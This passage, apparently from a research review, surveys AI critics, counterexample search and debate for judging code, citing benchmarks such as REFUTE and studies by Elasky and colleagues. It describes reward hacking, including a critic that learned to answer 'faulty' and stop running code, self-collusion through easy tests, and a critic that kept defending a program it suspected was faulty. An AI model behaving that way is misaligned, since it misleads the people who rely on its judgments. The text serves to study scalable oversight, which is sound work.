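*SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) adds a reward for the form of the critique. Its critic lists what the program must do, where the draft falls short and which unusual cases to check. In one example, the task is to count the different three-digit even numbers that can be made from given digits. A draft counted 022, and the critic pointed out that the first digit can't be zero. Part of the reward is the improvement in the program's test score after revision. The rest depends on how closely the critique resembles one by a stronger model and on how another model rates its usefulness. These last two measures discourage rambling, but both reward a critique that looks right, and the stronger model's critiques may contain mistakes.

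With the fully trained critic, the generator solved 39.4% of the problems on the benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.6% without a critic. Reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little of this gain, since the generator already solved 36.6% with the critic before any training. On the hard subset of BigCodeBench, the generator solved 62 of 148 tasks when the critic had only learned to imitate the stronger model's critiques, and 63 when the critic had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues remark that a critique can be well organised and fluent without helping anyone repair the program.

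*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic to predict test results. The critic reads a program, writes a short diagnosis and gives a probability that the program will pass. Training rewards it for predicting the result correctly, for scoring passing programs above failing ones, and for naming the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong output. To earn these rewards, at least part of what the critic says has to be true.

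The critic's score also helps to train the model that writes the code, but only to the extent that it agrees with the tests. For each problem, that model writes eight programs. Program *i* receives

*A*ᵢ + *αρS*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ reflects its test result and *S*ᵢ the critic's score, each relative to the other seven programs. The constant *α* is 0.5, and *ρ* measures how well the critic's ranking matches the test results, from −1 to 1. If the critic's ranking is unrelated to the results, *ρ* is near zero and its opinion hardly counts. If the critic has them backwards, *ρ* is negative and its preferences count in reverse. The trained system solved an average of 48.3% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for training on test results alone. Without the safeguard of *ρ*, it solved 46.0%.

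Training also made the critic's probabilities more reliable. Before training, they differed from the actual pass rates by about 21 percentage points on average, mostly because the critic expected plausible but faulty programs to pass. After training, the gap was about 6 points. But when shown one passing and one failing program, the trained critic gave the passing one a higher score only about 73% of the time, so it can't replace the tests. Cao and He use it to decide which programs to run first.

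A model can predict the type of failure correctly and still misdiagnose the bug. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval program in Jin and Chen's experiment, its explanation matched the symptom 98% of the time but the type of bug only 59% of the time. Most faulty programs give the wrong output, so an explanation can match the symptom without identifying the bug. Cao and He take the failure type from the runner's report, which can show that an output was wrong but not which line caused the error or why.

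All these methods also depend on the tests used in training. For example, a critic trained on BigCodeBench's original date-series task would learn to flag correct code as wrong.

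## Finding inputs that break a program

A critic trained like ExecuCritic can tell a judge that a program will probably fail, but not on which input. If the critic also names an input, the judge can run the program on it to check whether it fails. Finding such an input takes several steps, and models could rarely do it at the start of 2025.

### From a suspicion to a counterexample

Suppose that a contest problem supplies a list of between 1 and 200,000 whole numbers, each from minus one billion to one billion. The task is to print the largest sum of any unbroken run of at least one number. A contestant submits this program:

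```
n = int(input())
numbers = list(map(int, input().split()))
best = current = 0
for x in numbers:
    current = max(0, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
```

The critic reads the description and the program and forms a hypothesis about the fault. Here `best` starts at 0 and can only rise, so the program should print 0 when every number is negative, as if an empty run were allowed. The critic then writes a generator, a short program that prints an input:

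```
print(3)
print(-5, -2, -7)
```

A validator checks that this input obeys the limits in the description. It would reject an empty list, for example. The runner then executes the suspect program and a trusted solution on the input and compares their outputs. The trusted solution prints −2 and the suspect program prints 0, so the critic has a counterexample.

Random testing would almost never find this fault, because a list of 50 random numbers from the permitted range has about one chance in a quadrillion of being entirely negative.

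Critics write a generator instead of the input itself because some faults appear only on very large inputs. For example, a program that is correct but too slow may fail only on a list of 200,000 numbers, which would be impractical for a model to write out. When a problem has several right answers, the runner also needs a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable.

On Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, competitors can "hack" each other's solutions by submitting inputs that break them. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scores a model by the share of faulty programs it breaks, with one input per program. *CodeHacker* (2026) also imitates Codeforces hacking. The model supplies only the input, never the expected output, so it cannot win by making up a wrong output.

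### REFUTE

In February 2025, Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect Codeforces submissions that human experts had broken. They filtered out submissions that random inputs would expose, so a model has to find the fault. The model sees the problem and the faulty program, then writes a generator for an input that should break the program. In one version of the experiment it could only read the code, and in another it could execute code up to ten times before answering. The table gives percentages, and the first column is an estimate from each model's contest rating, not a count of problems it solved.

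| Model | Could solve (estimate) | Broke, reading only | Broke, running code | Broke, reading with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

OpenAI's o3-mini, the best performer, broke fewer than 10% of the programs, although judging by its rating it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch. Claude 3.5 was poor at both tasks, so its gap was much smaller. R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, had become far better at solving contest problems but not much better at finding other people's mistakes.

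Showing the models a correct solution barely helped, and it made Claude 3.5 and R1 worse. The critic can use a correct solution to find the right output for any input, but its main difficulty is choosing the input. Comparing the two programs may not help much with that, because they often use different methods and differ in almost every line. The correct solution was more useful for automatic search. With DeepSeek V3, an automatic search over many inputs broke 4.0% of the programs without a correct solution, and 15.1% when it could compare outputs with one.

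Checking a counterexample is easy, since a runner can do it in seconds, but finding one takes a search that can be as hard as any puzzle. REFUTE suggests that people conflate these two tasks when they expect checking work to be easier than producing it, an expectation behind much of the hope for AI critics. For example, one program might report whether a completed grid solves a particular sudoku, while another always answers "no". The two programs differ only on the solution, so finding an input that separates them requires solving the sudoku. Similarly, a model that can write a correct program for a contest problem can use it to recognise a counterexample, but still has to find one.

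The scores are also low because Sinha and colleagues kept only programs with faults that random inputs miss. Many ordinary bugs are easier to expose.

### What models could do by late 2026

The leading models of 2026 can break most faulty contest programs on the first attempt. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on two newer collections. UOJ-Bench contains programs submitted to a public contest site, the Universal Online Judge. Its 1,046 "hard" programs passed the site's standard tests before somebody broke them with a new input, which makes them the closest match to REFUTE. Another 479 failed the standard tests. USACO-Judge has 900 programs, 600 of them faulty, for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests.

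Each model had one attempt per program. A separate system checked the input, and no model saw the result. Models without tools could only read the code and write a generator. Models with tools could also run code and write their own tests, but had no access to the official tests or the trusted solution. The table shows the percentage of faulty programs that each model broke.

| Model | Could run code | UOJ-Bench, hard | USACO-Judge, hard | All faulty programs |
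|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 77.0 | 92.0 | 81.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 67.1 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 22.0 | 41.5 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 49.4 | 65.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | No | 10.9 | 21.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Yes | 31.5 | 45.9 | 40.6 |
| ARBITER | Yes | 50.7 | 79.4 | 62.7 |

ARBITER is the Qwen model after further training in finding counterexamples. The programs are not the ones in REFUTE, so the difference between 9% and 77% doesn't measure progress on a single scale. A rough check is to compare GPT-5.5 with gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B broke 20.1% of the hard UOJ programs, though it was never OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

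Running code helped much more than it had in REFUTE. It raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 16.1% to 40.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 31.3% to 57.8%. Some of the gain may come from extra thinking, since the Qwen model wrote four to six times as much text per program when it had tools.

On the hard UOJ programs, Claude Opus 4.8 offered a counterexample in only 75% of cases, but about 90% of its valid inputs broke the program. For most of the programs it failed to break, it had declared the program correct, and a judge who trusted that verdict would have wrongly endorsed the program.

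The models also raised false alarms on the hard part of USACO-Judge, where GPT-5.5 rejected about 20% of the correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8 about 32%. A judge who requires a working counterexample can ignore all of these rejections, because none of the inputs offered breaks the program. If the judge accepts every program that GPT-5.5 fails to break, all 210 correct programs are accepted along with about 34 of the 420 faulty ones, so roughly one accepted program in seven is faulty. That share depends on there being two faulty programs for every correct one, and on the judge having a validator and a trusted solution.

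The leading models differ more in how well they write complete tests, which need an expected output as well as an input. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines code for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate quantities such as stress by dividing an object into small pieces. A generated test succeeds if it accepts the reference program and rejects every faulty version in a set. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both wrote correct programs 82.4% of the time at the first attempt, but 82.6% of Astra's tests succeeded, compared with 53.2% of Argon's. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1% of the time, yet 74.3% of its tests succeeded. Skill at writing programs evidently still doesn't guarantee skill at testing them, or vice versa.

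### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

In the contest experiments, the expected output comes from a trusted solution. When a model writes tests for everyday software, it usually has to supply the expected output itself, often while looking at the program. Asked to test the two-line leap-year function, it might write this:

```
assert is_leap(1900) == True
```

The function returns True for 1900, so the test passes, but it would fail on a corrected function. This can happen unintentionally, unlike the deliberate choice of favourable tests, and can mislead a judge just as badly.

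Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, asked 11 models to write tests under five conditions: the task description alone, the description with correct code, the description with faulty code, correct code alone, and faulty code alone. They ran the tests on a correct program to check their expected outputs, and on a set of faulty programs to count the bugs they caught. On HumanEval, 80.4% of the tests were right when the models saw the description with correct code, but only 57.1% were right when they saw it with faulty code. The share of bugs detected fell from 87.4% to 75.0%.

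The effect was proportionally larger on 41 examples from real projects, where the models detected 13.5% of the bugs after seeing correct code and 7.1% after seeing faulty code, though the sample is small and the models are now old. Huang and colleagues also found that models were less easily misled by code they had written themselves, which is mildly reassuring if a proposer tests its own work. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports the same bias in 24 Java projects, where the expected outputs that models wrote mostly matched what the program did rather than what its developers intended. These outputs could still detect more faults than those from EvoSuite, an older test generator.

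The bias has not gone away. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. They inserted small faults into the changed code and kept those that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, having seen the code before and after the change. It could run its test and revise it for up to six rounds. Charoosaei and colleagues ran every finished test on the faulty code and on the original:

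| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that required the faulty behavior outnumbered tests that revealed the fault by between 3.5 and 6.5 to one. In one case, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

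The design makes this outcome more likely, because the model kept revising a test until it passed on the faulty code. A test that revealed the fault could survive only if the model ran out of rounds first. But Charoosaei and colleagues copied this procedure from existing test generators, which discard failing tests or change them until they pass. So the result is better evidence about a common way of using models than about what a model would do if asked to look for faults. Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-defending tests through later changes to the projects, and between 83% and 91% still passed only on the faulty code at the end. A developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail and might well conclude that the fix was wrong.

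One countermeasure is to tell the model what the program is for. Huang and colleagues found that adding a description improved the accuracy of tests by 18% and bug detection by 34%. A stricter countermeasure is to hide the program from the model. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 26 articles about model-written oracles and found that 75% instead put the program under test in the prompt.

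A critic who can't see the program has to write tests from a description alone. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code-A1* that such tests tend to be generic and to miss the faults of a particular program. For example, a critic who had never seen the run-of-numbers program would have no special reason to try a list of negative numbers.

A model can choose a test's input with the program in view and then work out the expected output without it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) does roughly this. It takes inputs on which a faulty and a correct program behave differently, discards the original expected outputs, and asks a model to write new ones from the description, without showing it the faulty program. Selecting the inputs this way requires a correct program, but writing the expected outputs doesn't.

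The expected output can also come from another program. In one review that Deng and colleagues describe, ARBITER examined a solution to a problem about sums in a grid. It wrote its own slow but simple solution, compared the two on 100,000 random inputs, found no difference, and correctly accepted the program. A slow solution is useful because it is easier to get right, and its author can write it from the problem description without copying the fast program's method.

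Comparing many fast solutions works less well if they all come from one model. Deng and colleagues list results for picking one of 64 programs written by the same Qwen model. A random pick was correct 66.2% of the time. Picking the program whose outputs best agreed with the others' gave 70.0%, and a perfect choice would have given 86.3%. ARBITER reached 82.6% with one review of each program, though on a fresh sample of programs and with a different amount of computation.

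### Training a program writer and a test writer together

Developers can train a model to write better tests by rewarding it when its tests catch faults. But a reward of one point for each test that a program fails is easy to cheat. The two-line function fails the test `assert is_leap(2023) == True`, but a correct function would too, because the expected output is wrong. Giving one point for each test that correct programs pass instead encourages tests so easy that faulty programs also pass them.

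Test writers face a trade-off between breaking a program and being right, because inputs that are harder for the program also tend to be harder for the test writer to solve. An early method called UTGen addressed this by using a known solution during training. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that UTGen trained models on correct tests derived from the solution and on incorrect tests derived from altered versions of it.

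Wang and colleagues' method, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests, and does not need a known solution. For each problem the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The software runs every program on those 16 tests and on a few trusted tests that come with the problem. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and programs that pass all of them count as correct.

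The reward for tests comes from asking how far a test helps to tell a correct program from a faulty one. Let *p*ᵤ be the probability that a generated test has the right expected output, *p*₀₁ the probability that a faulty program passes a right test, and *p*₀₀ the probability that a faulty program passes a wrong one. Wang and colleagues assume that correct programs pass every right test and fail every wrong one. The correct program's average lead per test is then

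*μ* = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀.

If *μ* is positive, the correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than the faulty one, given enough tests. With *m* tests, the probability is at least about 1 − e^(−*μ*²*m*/8). For *μ* = 0.5, this lower bound reaches 95% at 96 tests. The proof assumes the tests are independent, which is optimistic when one model writes them all.

In training, CURE estimates *μ* for each test with a rule. If every correct program passes the test, the test's reward is the number of faulty programs that fail it. Otherwise the reward is minus the number of faulty programs that pass it. Suppose ten of the 16 programs are correct and six are faulty. A correct test that four of the faulty programs fail gets a reward of 4. A test that all 16 programs pass gets 0. An incorrect test that all the correct programs fail but three faulty ones pass gets −3.

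A wrong test that every program fails earns 0, the same as a harmless easy one. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group average, so if most of the other tests scored −3, a 0 is above average and the model becomes more likely to write similar tests. The rule can also penalize a good test. If a faulty program passes the trusted tests, CURE counts it as correct and treats a new test that catches its fault as wrong.

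Averaged over two Qwen2.5 models and five benchmarks, CURE still raised the share of tests with the right expected output by 37.8 percentage points. It raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.3 points. When the model wrote 16 programs and submitted the one that passed the most of the model's own tests, the share of problems solved rose by 9.0 points. On the Codeforces problems, the larger model's share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, but the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose only from 7.3% to 12.1%.

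CURE and REFUTE set different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In REFUTE, models solved problems far more often than they found faults. A test writer in CURE can choose any input, including one small enough to work out by hand, and does not have to break a particular program. When Wang and colleagues compared rewards, faulty programs still passed 36.5% of the correct tests under CURE's reward and 42.2% under the simpler reward for tests that correct programs pass.

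Code-A1 uses one model to write programs and another to write tests, with opposed rewards. A single model that does both, and can see the program while writing the tests, can make its programs look good by writing easy tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this self-collusion. Earlier methods prevented it by hiding the program from the test writer. Code-A1 can let the test writer read the program and target its weak points, because the test writer is not rewarded when the program passes.

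The program writer's reward is the share of tests it passes, half from the new tests and half from a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed. The test writer's reward is

*R* = *αV* + (1 − *α*)*D*,

where *V* is the share of its tests that are valid and *D* measures difficulty. When the Mistake Book is empty, *D* is simply the share of the new tests that the program fails. Later, it depends on whether the new tests are harder than those in the book. Wang, Yan and colleagues set *α* to 0.5.

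Here too, an invalid test can earn reward, this time by design. Before running the tests, the software checks each expected output against a known solution and corrects it if it is wrong. Five tests with wrong outputs but well-chosen inputs can therefore score *V* = 0 and *D* = 1, for a reward of 0.5. Five correct tests that the program passes score *V* = 1 and *D* = 0, which also gives 0.5. This makes sense in training because the model learns to choose good inputs before it can predict the outputs. Without a known solution to correct the outputs, the same scoring would reward the test writer for false failures.

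Models trained this way wrote programs at least as well as models trained on human-written tests at all three sizes tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter test-writing model scored 15.29 on a combined measure of test quality, slightly higher than the 14.72 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model without this training.

ARBITER's developers trained only the critic, on 20,000 programs written by other models. At first they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether a program was acceptable. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the critic could do well by usually answering "faulty". It almost stopped running code, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one. Its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

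Deng and colleagues therefore made most of the reward depend on a working counterexample. For a faulty program, the correct verdict earns 0.05, a generator that runs adds 0.05, a permitted input adds 0.10, an input that breaks the program adds 0.75, and naming the right type of failure adds 0.05. A wrong test earns almost nothing because the model never states an expected output and the trusted solution decides whether the program failed. No input could prove a correct program right, so the model gets the full 1.00 for accepting one, which it can still do by guessing.

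The reward doesn't depend on whether the critic's written explanation is true. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's explanations and, for programs that compiled, compared them with the inputs it had supplied. The input broke the program 71.6% of the time when the explanation was right and 10.3% of the time when it was wrong or empty, so a judge who sees a program fail can't be sure that the critic's explanation is correct.

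## Debates over code judged by reading alone

In most published debates over code, neither the debaters nor the judge can run the program. A judge who could run it on a critic's input could see it fail without understanding the critic's explanation, but these judges have only the explanation. The experiments therefore measure how well a judge can tell a true account of a program from a false one. The researchers use the tests afterwards to find out who was right.

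### Non-programmers as judges

In 2024, researchers at New York University tested whether debate could help a judge who understands far less than the debaters. They recruited five people with no programming experience and showed them a Python function, an input and two possible outputs, one correct and one made up by GPT-4. The judges could question the models and search the web, but were given no way to run the function. In a debate, two models argued for different outputs. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one output, chosen at random.

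In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued in ten debates and ten consultancies about short HumanEval problems. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with "I", and the input was "Hello world", so the correct output was 0. The consultant defending the answer 1 claimed that an abstract logic within the function treated "Hello world" as meeting the condition. The judge became suspicious because the consultant kept using words like "metaphorically" when asked for a reason. In one debate, a model admitted that the answer it was defending was implausible.

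The second pilot was the same size but used harder problems from the APPS collection, with Claude 3 Opus as the debater. Claude refused to help when a prompt hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed such wording. They also recorded an execution trace for each function, listing the values of its variables as it ran. The model defending the correct output received the true trace, while the model defending the wrong output received one that another copy of Claude had altered to support that output. The judges had no trace of their own to compare with either model's account.

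The models still argued too badly for a falsified trace to be a severe test of debate. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. Judges did so well in consultancies that debate had little room to improve on them, and the researchers dropped the project. They did not count the result as evidence against debate, because the test only works if a dishonest consultant can fool people. The judges' reasoning was not always sound, though. One accepted a correct answer mainly because the consultant gave the same evidence however the judge put the question, which a dishonest consultant could also have done.

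### Two wrong programs and one judge

Later experiments mostly replaced the human judges with language models, which are cheaper and can judge thousands of debates. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind held debates about mathematics, coding, logic and images, including some in which the judge had to choose between two short programs for a word problem. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller there than in experiments where debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge. With code, the judge can already see every line but needs help working out what the code does.

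In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested debates in which the models chose their own answers. In the main format, two proposers each wrote a solution and then argued about both, and the judge could accept both or reject both. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The tasks came from an early repaired version of BigCodeBench and from ARC-AGI, whose puzzles require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a grid of coloured squares. BigCodeBench's tests determined whether the code was correct.

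One study compared debate with consultancy under 16 conditions, varying the tasks, the models, the number of proposers and whether debaters could pick the best of four draft speeches. Debate made judges less accurate than consultancy did in 11 conditions, made no difference in four, and made them more accurate in one, which involved puzzles. On the coding tasks, judges did significantly better when they saw only the programs than after either kind of debate.

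Debate reduced the judge's accuracy most when both proposers were wrong. In the two-proposer debates between copies of GPT-5-mini about code, the judge was right in 11% of these cases, compared with 62% after consultancy. These cases were uncommon, since both proposers were right in 82% of rounds, but they are the cases where people most need a judge. Across all the faulty programs, the judge wrongly endorsed 30% when it saw only the code, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate.

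According to Elasky and Nakasako, this happened because each debater answered the other's objections confidently, which led the judge to conclude that at least one of them must be right. Compared with seeing the code alone, a consultant's speech changed the judge's mind in 4.6% of cases and a debate changed it in 21%. About three quarters of the changes after a debate were for the worse. In a later account of the project, the researchers say they abandoned this two-proposer format because a debater whose reward depends only on its own answer has no incentive to engage with the other debater's.

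A few months later, Elasky and colleagues blamed the 90% figure on the benchmark's ambiguous descriptions and faulty tests. Faulty tests probably made debate look worse than it was, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Consultancy used the same tasks and produced far fewer wrong endorsements. Faulty tests can explain that gap only if debate was much better at persuading judges to accept good code that the tests had rejected. Debate also did worse on some of the puzzles, whose answers are exact grids. With one GPT-5-mini proposer and no choice of speeches, judges were right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy.

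### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported better results with a single proposer and a critic. The proposer writes a program. The critic reads it, works through some inputs by hand and says whether it thinks the program is correct. The two then write two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round. The judge reads everything and decides whether the program would pass a set of hidden tests, and nobody can run the program before that decision.

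The critic loses if it rejects a program that the judge accepts, so it has a reason to accept good code. Debate experiments more often assign each debater a side. For example, the prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater a statement to defend and forbids it to concede.

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which does not reward a judge for accepting everything. Let *a* be the number of correct programs the judge accepts, *b* the faulty ones it accepts, *c* the correct ones it rejects and *d* the faulty ones it rejects. The judge gets one score for each kind of program,

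F1(correct) = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) and F1(faulty) = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 74 of 100 programs are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 74%. Its scores are 0.85 for the correct programs and 0 for the faulty ones, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

The table shows results for five pairs of models. The error rates count all wrong decisions about the proposer's answer. The last two columns show how often the judge did some checking of its own when its verdict was right.

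| Debaters and judge | Task | Critic wrong | Judge wrong, seeing only the answer | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 10.7% | 21.7% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 9.1% | 24.2% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 21.9% | 37.0% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
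| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 20.3% | 16.7% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.7% | 25.1% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, and the last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. For the larger Qwen pair, about 26 of every 100 programs were faulty. The judge accepted 16 of these after consultancy and about 9 after debate, and rejected 3 or 4 correct programs either way. Most of the benefit therefore came from the judge accepting fewer faulty programs.

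Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. The gpt-oss pair met neither condition. Its critic was wrong more often than its judge was when the judge read alone, and the judge did much less checking when it had a critic. This pair's judge was the one that invented a special case for *n* = 0 in a program that had none.

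The experiment had only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in every one, so it can't show how much each condition matters. The checking rates are also approximate, because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts using a questionnaire and no person had checked a sample of its labels.

The rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.833 with them and 0.846 when the judge saw only the program and the critic's opening statement, and the two procedures gave the same verdict 96% of the time. Leaving out the rebuttals reduced the cost from about 6 cents per problem to 2 cents. Adding a second consultant with its own solution did not close the gap to debate, so the benefit of debate did not come simply from the judge reading more text.

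### How a sceptical prompt inflated the gain

The gain of 14.0 points on code depends partly on the judge's instructions. Under the original prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence, trace at least one input and reject a program only if it could show a failing input. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points, because consultancy improved while debate did about as well as before. They treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate.

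The instructions resemble the sensible rule that a judge should not reject a program without a counterexample. But a judge who can't run the program has to find the counterexample by reading, and may invent one. In one debate, about a program that splits players into two teams, both debaters correctly said the program worked. The judge objected that a line of the form `R[prev_node] = next_node` would change the wrong entry when `prev_node` was −1, since Python counts negative positions from the end of a list. The line just before it, `if prev_node != -1:`, ruled this out. The judge then gave two different traces of the same example, both wrong, and rejected the program, which passed all ten hidden tests.

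A stronger judge also reduced the benefit of debate. With Qwen3.5-122B as both debaters and judge, the gain was 3.3 points under the original prompt and 1.9 under the simpler one, though the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. The larger model was already better at assessing programs by itself, so a critic of equal ability helped it less.

### The tree problem

One transcript from the larger Qwen pair shows how a judge that cannot run code can find a fault. The problem gives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and asks for a tree with *n* points. One point is the root, and every other point has a parent. A point's subtree is that point and everything below it. The sizes of all *n* subtrees must add up to *s*, and no point should have more children than necessary. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

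The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, so it missed impossible totals between *n* and 2*n* − 2. It passed four of the ten hidden tests.

When the judge saw only the program, it traced the examples in the problem statement and one other small case, then accepted the program. The critic began the debate by agreeing that the program was correct. It had traced five inputs by hand, but it wrongly expected the answer "Yes" for *n* = 2 and *s* = 2, although a tree with two points always has a total of 3.

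While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the bound of 2*n* − 1 and noticed that the program would probably get this input wrong. But it had already taken a position, and its instructions told it to present that position as correct throughout, so it decided to argue that the program was sound. The transcript includes this reasoning, and the proposer replied to the concern in its next speech, dismissing inputs such as *n* = 2 and *s* = 2 as extreme cases. The problem statement allows such inputs, and one of its examples has the answer "No".

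The judge then chose a new input, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and traced the program by hand. The program would print "Yes" and a tree with two points below the root. The tree's subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5 instead of 3. The judge rejected the program and ruled that the critic had been wrong to agree with it.

In their summary of the case, Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with giving the judge a claim to test, but the full transcript only partly supports this. The critic's reasoning contained the bound and probably prompted the judge's test, but its official stance and the rest of its argument supported the faulty program. A critic free to change its position would have served the judge better.

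### Whether judges check or copy

A judge can write out a careful trace and still follow the critic. After the first results, Elasky and colleagues counted how well judges did on code when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give the judges' recall, a measure of how many cases they identify correctly:

| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
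|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

A judge who always copied the critic would score 1 and 0. These judges did not go that far. The largest drop was in the Qwen pair that benefited most from debate, although reviewers found that its judge nearly always did its own checking. Critics are more likely to be wrong about hard programs, which would lower the judge's score even without copying. Elasky and colleagues still think much of the gain came from judges rubber-stamping a better critic. If so, the judge's checking offers limited protection against a critic that is wrong or dishonest.

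Critics seem more likely to reject correct answers in debates over code. They did so in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates. One critic traced a correct program through the first example in the problem but forgot a line that reduces a counter on each pass, so it concluded that the program prints −1 instead of the right answer, 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that false traces are more common with code because they look plausible to a reader who isn't running the program. An invented rule for a puzzle is harder to defend, since anyone can compare it with the worked examples.

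Most wrong endorsements occurred because judges did too little checking of their own. Judges in the two weaker pairs mostly restated a debater's claims and treated that as checking them. In 35% to 70% of wrong endorsements on code, depending on the pair, the judge traced only test cases that the proposer or the critic had supplied.

### Why the two studies disagree

The February and May experiments differ in so many ways that no single change can explain why debate lost in February and sometimes won in May. The May study used mostly stronger models, and contest problems with better tests. It had a critic to assess the proposer's program, and it prompted the models to try difficult inputs and work through them one by one. February's single-proposer debates also had a critic but still did worse than consultancy on code, so adding a critic was not enough by itself.

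The judges' ability is plausibly part of the explanation. The judges in the February study were small models, and the smallest judge in the May study, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from debate either. But a more capable judge does not always gain more from debate, since gpt-oss-20B was better than Qwen3.5-35B at assessing programs without help and still gained nothing. How capable the judge is relative to the particular critic seems to matter more.

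The different scoring explains little. One reader of the May results objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who divides its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing, and debate does make judges accept fewer programs. Elasky and colleagues replied that, by their calculation for the larger Qwen pair, a judge guessing at random but accepting programs as often as the real one would gain only about one point from debate. Plain accuracy on code also rose, by 7.6 points for this pair, 1.3 for the gpt-oss pair and 0.6 for the smaller Qwen pair, though neither of the last two increases was statistically significant.

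The same reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than an opponent. This is a more serious limitation, and the researchers accept that their debate is not adversarial. Their results show what a judge can gain from a critic that is mostly trying to be right, but leave open what happens when a capable critic is trying to win.

An extension to mathematics also shows why the choice of baseline matters. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code, scored 0.746 after debates about mathematics and 0.682 after consultancy, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate avoided the harm done by a persuasive consultant but did not improve on the judge's score from the solution alone.

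### Selecting and training debaters

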